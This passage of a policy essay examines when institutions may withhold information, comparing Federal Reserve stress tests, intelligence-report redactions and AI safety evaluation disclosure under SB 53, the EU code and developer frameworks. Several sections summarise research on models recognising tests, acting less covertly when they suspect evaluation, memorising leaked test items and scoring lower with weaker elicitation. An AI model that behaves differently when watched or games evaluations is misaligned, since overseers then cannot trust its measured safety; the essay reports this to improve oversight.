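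The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr again cast the only vote against them. The Fed expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*).

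Some details of the reform should make gaming harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes each year instead of one, and the Fed will count the larger loss, so a bank that arranges its trades to survive one crash may still lose heavily in the other. The 2025 proposal also moved the date of the accounts being tested from 31 December to 30 September. The Fed released its 2026 scenarios for comment in October, and on that timetable a bank would first see the scenario after the tested accounts had closed.

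The 2027 test will be the first to use models that have been through public comment, so nobody yet knows who is right. Barr's prediction is specific and the equations are now public, so outside economists should be able to see whether banks shift towards loans whose risk the models underestimate. If they do, the Fed will find it hard to reverse the disclosure because, as Barr pointed out, it cannot "un-disclose" a model and would have to replace it. An institution that is unsure about the harm therefore has some reason to publish in stages, since it can release more later.

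### Test questions in training data

AI developers have better evidence that publishing a test can spoil it. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web. Suppose an evaluator posts test questions with their answers. Other people copy them into projects, discuss them on forums and write up solutions. A developer collecting web pages for its next model picks up some of these copies, and training adjusts the model to predict the text, including the answers. When the model is next tested, it can recall an answer instead of working it out. The developer can find and delete exact copies in its training data, but will miss many translations and paraphrases.

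Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs of this in a public test made from bugs in real software projects. They gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them the project's files. The best result was 76% on tasks from the public test and 53% on tasks from other projects. Some of the gap may exist because the projects in the test are well known, so models would have read a lot about them anyway. Still, a model that names the right file so often without seeing the files is probably relying partly on memory.

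Disclosing a test does not always do much harm. Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but many of the leading models did about as well on both sets.

These findings are a good reason to keep the questions secret, but not the pass mark, the number of questions or the score, because none of these gives a model an answer to memorise. A developer that withholds the number of questions, or a pass mark it set itself, prevents readers from judging whether its result means anything. Suppose a developer says that a model is safe because it scored 55% on a test of dangerous knowledge, below the threshold of 60%. If the test had 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and the model's true ability could easily be above the threshold.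 With 1,000 questions, the margin is about three points, and the claim is much more convincing.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less during emissions tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. These models were from the first half of 2025, and later ones may well be better at it.

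A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied whether OpenAI's models would secretly break rules or withhold information. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to act covertly. A reassuring result may therefore partly reflect a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

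It is much less clear that publishing tests causes the problem. Published tests and the discussion around them teach later models what tests look like, but a model can also recognise a secret test from an implausible story or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. Neither study measured how much publication adds. A clumsy scenario kept secret may give a worse measurement than a realistic scenario that is published. A developer could also report how often its model seemed to suspect a test, which would warn readers without revealing any scenario.

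### Questions that contain dangerous knowledge

Some test questions could help a reader cause harm. A good question about laboratory work covers a step where people often fail, and its answer explains how to succeed. A few hundred of these on a dangerous subject would make a useful troubleshooting guide. A cybersecurity test may include a working method of breaking into a real program, which also works outside the test until the program's users install a fix. Test writers can avoid that danger by inventing a program with a deliberate flaw, but the results are then weaker evidence about real attacks.

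Evaluators can publish a lot about such tests without releasing the questions. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, and did not release the full set to the public. They report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. Readers learn how long the test was, whom the model was compared with and how wide the gap was, details missing from the reports that claimed only a score "above human average". They still cannot judge whether the questions are good, or whether someone who answered them correctly could do the laboratory work.

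By contrast, Li and colleagues (2024) published the *WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after removing questions that seemed too sensitive. Anyone can run this test and check a developer's score. But it measures knowledge that is only close to the dangerous kind, so a model could do well on it without being much help to an attacker.

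There is no well-known case of anyone using a published test question to make a biological weapon. This is only slightly reassuring, because evaluators have withheld the most dangerous questions and an attacker would be unlikely to say where the idea came from. Even without such a case, the content of the questions is a strong enough reason to keep them secret. The same reason applies to the answers and to any transcripts in which a model reveals them, but not to the experts' average score.

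### The six secret opinions

When an intelligence agency claims that disclosure would be harmful, outsiders seldom find out whether the agency was right. Some opinions of the US surveillance court are an exception, because the government fought to keep them secret and later released them.

The agencies at first withheld six of the 79 significant opinions and orders in full, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for them. According to *Court denies EFF effort to obtain classified significant surveillance court opinions*, the government claimed that revealing even a single word would endanger national security. A federal court in California accepted that claim in 2019.

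On 12 August 2022 the government released them after all, with redactions. ODNI (2022) listed seven documents. It had previously held back six on national security grounds and one through an administrative error. EFF reports that the government confirmed the six were the ones it had kept secret in the lawsuit, and that it should have handed over the seventh at the time.

Within about three years, the government went from claiming that releasing even one word of the documents was too dangerous to releasing parts of them. The circumstances may have changed. One opinion, which allowed the government to use the identity numbers of phones and SIM cards to trace who had been in contact with whom, concerned a programme that had already ended. Or the original claim may have been too broad, as agencies have little reason to search a secret document for harmless sentences when a court will let them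 withhold all of it. The redactions were heavy, and EFF complained that it could not understand the importance of some of the documents, so the release doesn't show what would have happened if the government had published them in full.

Neither ODNI's announcement nor the PCLOB's account of the release mentions any damage. This is weak evidence that the release did none, because neither was meant to assess damage and the PCLOB's account describes the situation less than three weeks after the release.

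In 2025 the US government published tens of thousands of pages of files on the assassination of President Kennedy. A House of Representatives task force later reported "no evidence" that the latest releases had harmed US interests, according to JFK Facts (2026). The founder of JFK Facts helped write the task force's report and had long campaigned for the files' release. The files were also mostly about 60 years old, so their release is a poor guide to the effect of publishing what an agency did last year.

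The Kennedy release did hurt some people. The files contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, including living former congressional staff, and the White House had to promise them credit monitoring and new numbers. Redacting the Social Security numbers would have prevented this without hiding anything about the CIA.

### When disclosure did damage

Leaked hacking tools are a much clearer example of harm. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection that included EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft said the method had been stolen from the NSA. A month later criminals or state hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Britain's National Audit Office (2017), in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's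 236 health trusts. The health service estimated it had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, so the victims' failure to install it was also to blame. But the Shadow Brokers' publication of the working tool clearly led to the damage. If they had published only an inspector's finding that the NSA was slow to report software flaws to manufacturers, they would have revealed something important about the agency without giving criminals anything they could run.

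Claims that a single revealing fact did harm are harder to establish. The 9/11 Commission wrote that al-Qaeda's leaders stopped using a means of communication almost immediately after a leak to the *Washington Times* in 1998. Officials often said this was when the US lost the ability to listen to Osama bin Laden's satellite phone. Glenn Kessler of the *Washington Post* (2005) pointed out that other news organisations had mentioned the phone as early as 1996. The *Washington Times* article also appeared the day after American missiles hit bin Laden's camps, and the strikes alone gave him enough reason to stop using the phone. The leak may have contributed, but an agency that loses a source can rarely show what caused the loss.

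### Whether competitors benefit

AI companies often cite both competition and safety to justify secrecy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave both as reasons for not describing the model's size, training data or training method. But the same report included a long account of safety tests and their results, so OpenAI evidently thought it could publish those without helping its rivals too much.

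At least one competitor has used published safety work. In 2022 Anthropic released a collection of human judgements about which of two AI responses was more helpful or less harmful. Meta's paper on Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) lists that collection among the data used to train the systems that scored the model's answers. This shows that detailed safety material can save a competitor some work. Whether that counts as harm is debatable, because Anthropic published the data for others to use and the result was presumably a safer Llama 2.

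Researchers developed the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers partly for safety, and every major developer now uses it to make better products. A company therefore has some reason to worry that publishing a new safety method in full would help its rivals. That worry is much less plausible for a pass mark or a statement that a promised test took place. A bad score might show rivals that the company's safeguards are weak, and the company could lose customers as a result, but accountability is supposed to have that effect.

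Companies have also published no estimate of how much past safety disclosures harmed them. They may have private evidence, and a firm that lost an advantage through disclosure might prefer not to reveal it. A regulator asked to accept commercial secrecy could reasonably ask to see any such evidence.

The table rates the public evidence that disclosing each of the four layers does harm. The method includes the number of questions and the pass mark, but the evidence of harm in that column concerns test items, working tools and detailed techniques.

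| Harm | Text | Status | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming or memorising a test | Missing | Missing | Weak for scores, strong if the records include test items | Strong for car tests and AI test items, only predicted for bank models |
| Helping a model recognise a test | Missing | Missing | Weak | Weak: models do recognise tests, but nobody has isolated the effect of publication |
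| Spreading dangerous knowledge | Missing | Missing | Weak for scores, plausible for transcripts | Strong for working hacking tools, plausible but undocumented for biology questions |
| Warning intelligence targets | Missing for redacted court opinions | Missing | Disputed | Mostly secret, so outsiders cannot judge it |
| Helping competitors | Missing | Missing | Missing | Some, from Meta's use of Anthropic's data |

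## Who decides what may be withheld

Nobody has good evidence of how much harm most kinds of disclosure would cause, so what the public can read depends heavily on who decides.

Suppose an AI developer's report contains 20 test results, four of them bad, and five must be withheld from the published version. If somebody picked the five at random, the chance of removing all four bad ones would be about one in 1,000. If the developer picks, it can remove all four every time. It might even do so honestly, because a bad result often describes a weakness that an attacker could use. Readers would then see 15 good results, and unless the published version marked the cuts, they wouldn't know that up to a quarter of the original results could be bad.

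### Asterisks in a parliamentary report

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee writes its reports from secret evidence and then agrees with the agencies on what to remove. An agency that wants a passage cut must show how publishing it would do damage, for example by revealing a target or a source. If the committee refuses and the agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The committee then sends the report to the prime minister, who makes the final decision under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The prime minister must consult the committee, but can then make it leave out anything he or she thinks would prejudice the agencies' work.

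The committee prints three asterisks wherever it has removed something, and the Act requires it to state whether the prime minister has excluded any material. In one of its 2018 reports, a whole section appears only as asterisks. Readers can still tell that the committee thought the subject worth a section and that somebody judged it too sensitive to print. A member of Parliament can ask a minister about it, and a later inquiry can examine it.

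Asterisks do not show that a report was delayed, though. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson, then prime minister, a report on the threat from Russia, after agreeing the redactions with the agencies. He did not clear it before Parliament dissolved for a general election. Parliament then took months to form a new committee, and the public could not read the report until July 2020.

In the US, Senate rules let the intelligence committee ask the full Senate to publish classified material over the president's objection, but senators have generally preferred to negotiate. In 2014 the CIA led the government's review of what to redact from the summary of the committee's report on the CIA's own treatment of detainees. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that more than 85% of the text remained. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, refused to publish that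 version because she thought the cuts hid facts that supported the findings. The two sides negotiated for about four more months before the committee released the summary. The 85% figure sounded generous, and an outsider could not have made Feinstein's objection because only someone who had read the redacted text could judge whether it mattered.

### Anderson's fuller text and Saunders's test

Anderson, who reviewed the work of MI5 and the police after the 2017 attacks, chose to submit a fuller text and let others cut it. A reviewer who tries to write something safe to publish from the start has to guess what the agencies will object to, and will probably leave out too much. Those omissions never appear on a list of redactions. If he includes the passages, an official has to ask for each one to be removed, and the reviewer knows exactly what was withheld from the public. The officials still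 make the cuts, so this works best with a reviewer who would complain publicly if they distorted his findings.

Saunders, the chairman of the Manchester inquiry, had more power. MI5 had to satisfy him that publishing a piece of evidence would do harm. He held that courts and inquiries must not "salute the flag", meaning that they should not accept a claim of damage just because an agency invokes national security.

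Even so, he often agreed with the agencies. In 2019, when he was investigating the deaths as a coroner, he accepted that some evidence about what MI5 and the police had known should stay secret. A coroner cannot hear evidence in secret, so he would have had to exclude it. The government therefore replaced the inquests with a public inquiry, which could hold closed hearings. This separated two decisions that institutions tend to treat as one: whether the public may read something and whether an investigator may use it.

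Even Saunders did not have unlimited control. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister can restrict what an inquiry publishes, though doing so would mean overruling a judge who had read the evidence. Anyone affected by a chairman's ruling can also ask a court to review it.

### What California lets a developer remove

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

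A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must also "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

If a company wanted to remove the pass mark for its virology test, for example, it would have to disclose the removal with a statement like "We have removed the pass mark for a biology test to protect public safety." A virologist could then object that knowing the pass mark would not help anyone make a weapon. This is close to the public debate about secrecy that Thompson wanted.

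But the developer decides whether a cut is necessary. It does not need anyone's approval or have to send the full version to a regulator. The five-year rule means only that the full version will still exist if an investigator asks for it.

A developer that wants to hide a bad result can also leave it out of a summary instead of redacting it. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, and leaving a result out of one is not obviously a redaction, so the developer probably does not have to explain the omission. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

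The rule against false statements may fill part of this gap. A large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it has implemented its framework or whether it has complied. A summary that reported 15 good results and omitted four bad ones might break this rule even if every sentence in it were true.

The rule does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. So if a company spokesman passes on a wrong account he had good reason to believe, much as MI5's corporate witness did in Manchester, the public is misinformed without anyone having broken the law.

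Legislators added the exception late in the bill's passage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made confidential the risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally. Summaries of those assessments now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

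The maximum penalty for each violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so a reader who suspects a company has redacted something without good reason can complain but cannot take the company to court.

Employees are better placed than readers to notice a bad redaction, because they may have seen the original. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, as are the companies' own reports of safety incidents. From 2027 the state will produce annual reports with anonymised totals, which may show how many serious incidents there were but not which companies had them.

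The closest thing to enforcement so far concerns security incidents, not redaction. At the end of September 2026, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. His announcement referred to compliance with California laws in general and did not name SB 53. But a subpoena lets the state ask for documents the public cannot see, so the duty to keep unredacted copies could eventually matter.

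### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most of the largest Western developers signed its chapter on safety, although Meta refused. A signatory gives its full safety framework and its full risk report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The company publishes summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and it may leave out whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

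A European official can therefore compare the summary with the original and see what is missing. In California, nobody routinely does this. But a Californian reader should at least find an explanation where a company has redacted something, while the European code has no similar rule for what a summary omits. The European system depends much more on whether officials make the comparison and object to what they find.

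The Commission can also impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that breach their duties under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's SB 53. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where SB 53 normally gives them 15 days, and it allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

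A document that one regulator holds in confidence may be useful to another. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that Virginia's AI task force will ask companies for the confidential briefings and reports they have given to New York's financial regulator and the European AI Office. Companies may refuse, since this is only a request. If they agree, more officials will be able to notice when a company tells different regulators different things, but the public will see no more than before.

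AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who can read the full documents could tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure. But this will help readers only if auditors examine the redactions. An auditor who checks only that the company followed its framework could pass a company that had published a misleading version of the results.

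Congress may add its own rules. Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and would override only weaker state laws.

### Developers' own rules

Of the developers' own arrangements, Anthropic's is the most detailed. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, with some redactions. In certain circumstances it must also have outside experts review the report. The reviewers are to be free of major conflicts of interest, see a version with few or no redactions, and publish their assessment.

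An external reviewer who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions can tell the public whether the redactions change what a reader would conclude. Anthropic still picks the reviewers and decides what to redact. When it introduced the policy, it said its models did not yet require an external review.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to disclosing what it tested, what it found and why it decided to release a model. OpenAI may redact or summarise this information where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The framework does not assign anyone outside the company to check the redactions or summaries. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year focuses more on informing governments. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, the company aims to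 inform the appropriate authorities, subject to confidentiality. Google DeepMind itself decides when these conditions are met.

All three companies reserve the right to protect commercial information. This is reasonable in principle, but the details most useful for judging a risk may also be valuable to a rival. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, if a safeguard works only because of an unusual training method, a reader cannot judge it without knowing something about the method.

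### Who controls an evaluator's report

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two developers at once.

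Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, according to one person familiar with the matter.

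A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to remove secrets from it. When a company removes a paragraph, the evaluator can point to the gap. If the company refuses to approve the report, there may be no report, and readers may not know that anything is missing. Anthropic reasonably worries that firms still learning how its models work might publish mistakes, but it could address this by publishing its objections next to the report instead of taking a veto.

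OpenAI's position is better for readers, but it leaves open what counts as "major". In the example of the 20 test results, removing one number might look like a minor edit even if that number were the only one above the danger threshold. An evaluator could avoid disputes over what is major by reporting every cut and the reason for it, as California requires developers to do.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. These conditions depend on one another because the right to publish a harsh finding is less useful to an evaluator that fears losing access.

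Evaluators can tell readers about the conditions they worked under. Several have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about access, time and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes one such disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed this without revealing any test questions, and readers who know it will put less weight on a reassuring result.

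An evaluator's conflicts of interest can be easy to miss. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which also partners with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to companies. NPR found that the press releases announcing the evaluation did not address this. By contrast, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

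Outside auditing may soon become more common, but the findings may not be made public. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by the end of December, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The reported terms do not commit them to publishing what the auditors or board committees find.

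The table compares the main arrangements. The last column is about the cuts themselves, not what they contain.

| Arrangement | Who has the last word | Who can challenge a cut after seeing the full text | Are readers told that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK parliamentary committee | The prime minister | The committee | Yes, by asterisks |
| Manchester inquiry | The chairman, unless a minister or court intervenes | MI5 and the police, if they think he has cut too little | Yes, he announced that there was a closed report |
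| California's SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general, after obtaining the documents | Yes for redactions, probably not for omissions from summaries |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, for the public version | The AI Office | Only in that the document is a summary |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Outside reviewers, when the policy requires them | Yes, and reviewers can comment on the cuts |
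| Evaluators' reports under OpenAI's stated practice | OpenAI, for confidential information | The evaluator | If the redactions are major and the evaluator discloses them |

### When the standard itself is secret

In all these cases, readers can see at least the outline of the rule the institution is supposed to follow, but the US government has withheld the rule itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished a framework for these reviews by the beginning of August but did not publish it.

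According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or say who took part. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The public cannot tell what Astra had to do to pass, or whether passing was possible.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper said the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law. The PCLOB took much the same view of surveillance in 2014, when it recommended publishing the scope of the government's powers while keeping operations secret.

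Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that the government should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But it argues that officials could safely publish the criteria for a review and the definition of a "covered model", meaning a model the framework applies to. Without this information, a company that fails cannot show that it was treated unfairly, and the public cannot rule out that a company passed because of its political connections.

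The usual argument that secrecy prevents gaming is weak here too. The Federal Reserve hid its models from the banks it was testing. But AI companies that take part in the government's reviews presumably know what the framework requires, so keeping it secret from everyone else does little to stop them from preparing for the test. The government could still hide the test questions from the companies.

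Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group wanted to know the framework's terms, which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said that even if material was unclassified, the government was not necessarily "going to broadcast [it] to everyone".

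The government first responded within two weeks, releasing 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except the names of two officials who had joined the discussions. Nearly everything else was redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents.

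The government sent a letter on 30 October with an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the index in detail. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another was a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record dealing with its legal authority. The other 28 were messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", outsiders whom the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it had derived the partners' names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

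Even this index shows that the framework exists as a finished document, along with its length, its date, and the government's legal reason for withholding each record. Protect Democracy can dispute those reasons without having read the withheld pages. A Californian who doubts a developer's redaction gets a similar explanation but has no right to sue.

The government's reasons are open to question. It withheld the framework on national security grounds, among others, under an exemption that covers only properly classified information. Yet TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian report on the lawsuit, had described the framework as unclassified and only some parts of the process, such as a way of deciding which models count as advanced, as classified. That description may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the framework later,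 which US rules allow even after someone has requested a document, provided that a senior official is involved. The government also claimed that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release, much as it once claimed that it could not safely reveal a single word of the surveillance court's opinions.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed in early November. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the government has to justify each exemption, although judges tend to defer to it on national security. The judge can also read the seven pages in private, which would leave the decision to someone who didn't write the framework and has no model that must pass it.

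## Ways to check an AI safety commitment without revealing the tests

Judges will not read the secret tests for every new AI model, so a developer that wants outsiders to believe it kept its safety commitments needs another way to show this without revealing the test questions.

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores 60% or more on its secret biology test without two safeguards: a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and identity checks on customers who want the filter switched off. The test has 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses. A high score is worrying because a model that can fix a failed experiment might also help someone make a biological weapon. The developer announces that its new model scored 52% and releases it without the safeguards.

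An outsider will want to know whether the developer ran the test and got 52%. Even if it did, the test may be poor, or the developer may not have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. And a well-run test may still not keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it.

Real commitments are rarely this precise, and those without a number are much harder to check. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, so it applies the safeguards as a precaution. Cotra thinks no company's public claims about loss of control cover all the important questions.

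### Publishing everything except the questions

The developer could publish a good deal about its test without printing a single question.

| Entry | What the developer might publish | What a reader could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Whether the model can find mistakes in virus experiments | Whether this skill matters for making a weapon |
| Number of questions | 200, all of them used | Whether that is enough for a precise result |
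| Human baseline | 20 virologists with internet access averaged 60% | Whether these were the right people to compare with |
| Effort to draw out the model's ability | Highest reasoning setting, web search on, safety training removed, 150 hours of staff time | Whether a determined user could get more out of the model |
| Pass mark | 60%, chosen before the test | Whether the mark is too high |
| Result | 52%, with a margin of error of seven points | Whether the model is clearly below the mark |
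| Who ran the test | The developer's staff, with questions from an outside firm | Whether either had a reason to want a low score |
| Log of redactions | Two cuts: the names of viruses (public safety) and a training method (trade secret) | Whether the reasons make sense |

With that margin of error, the model's true ability could be as high as 59%, which is uncomfortably close to the mark.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed reporting standard, turns a similar list into 28 criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. One criterion concerns whether the developer chose its pass mark before or after running the test. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed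 test could earn full marks if it gave readers enough information to see the flaws.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed then available. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, which left 23 to compare. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. Individual reports did worse. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only eight of 22 for another. By the same measure, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 at best, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met five of 19.

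None of the three included an example question, a full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's ability, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for the invented promise, because a pass mark is meant to establish in advance what would change the developer's mind.

Missing details about method can also mislead readers who have the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, suggesting no progress. SecureBio, which helped write the test, later gave both models a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but few readers could have known that the easier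 version might not show an improvement.

Reed and colleagues' three reports all predate STREAM, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is better in some respects. It gives the thresholds, the scores, who made the tests and, for some tests, the margins of error. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold for both. But the card refers readers to earlier cards for descriptions of the tests, and STREAM counts only what is in the report itself. Anthropic is also unclear about which version of the model produced which score. It writes in one place that it ran all the evaluations on the final version, and in another that several scores came from an earlier version with its safeguards removed.

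The same card shows how a technical change to a test could alter which models reach a pass mark. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. If the pass mark had been 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, which is reasonable when human experts average only 0.221.

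A developer can also lower a model's score by putting less effort into the test. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that a model may score differently if its reasoning effort is "high" instead of "max", and that reports don't always give the setting. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposes making public most of the entries in the table and one redacted example question. It would generally share the methods for drawing out a model's ability only within trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts want those methods published and suggests that a developer might at least disclose the hours it spent on them.

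The Forum also reports that some experts think a company should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, which bears directly on the invented developer. They argue that the company has less to hide in that case, and that outsiders have more reason to check because a low score allows the company to skip the safeguards.

Readers also need to know the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model, all of which can be published safely. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit this information.

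### A reviewer who vouches for the redactions

A reader of the invented report still has to take the developer's word for what is under the two redactions. In 2025, Anthropic tried to remedy this problem by giving METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and asking it to comment publicly on the redactions. The report argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

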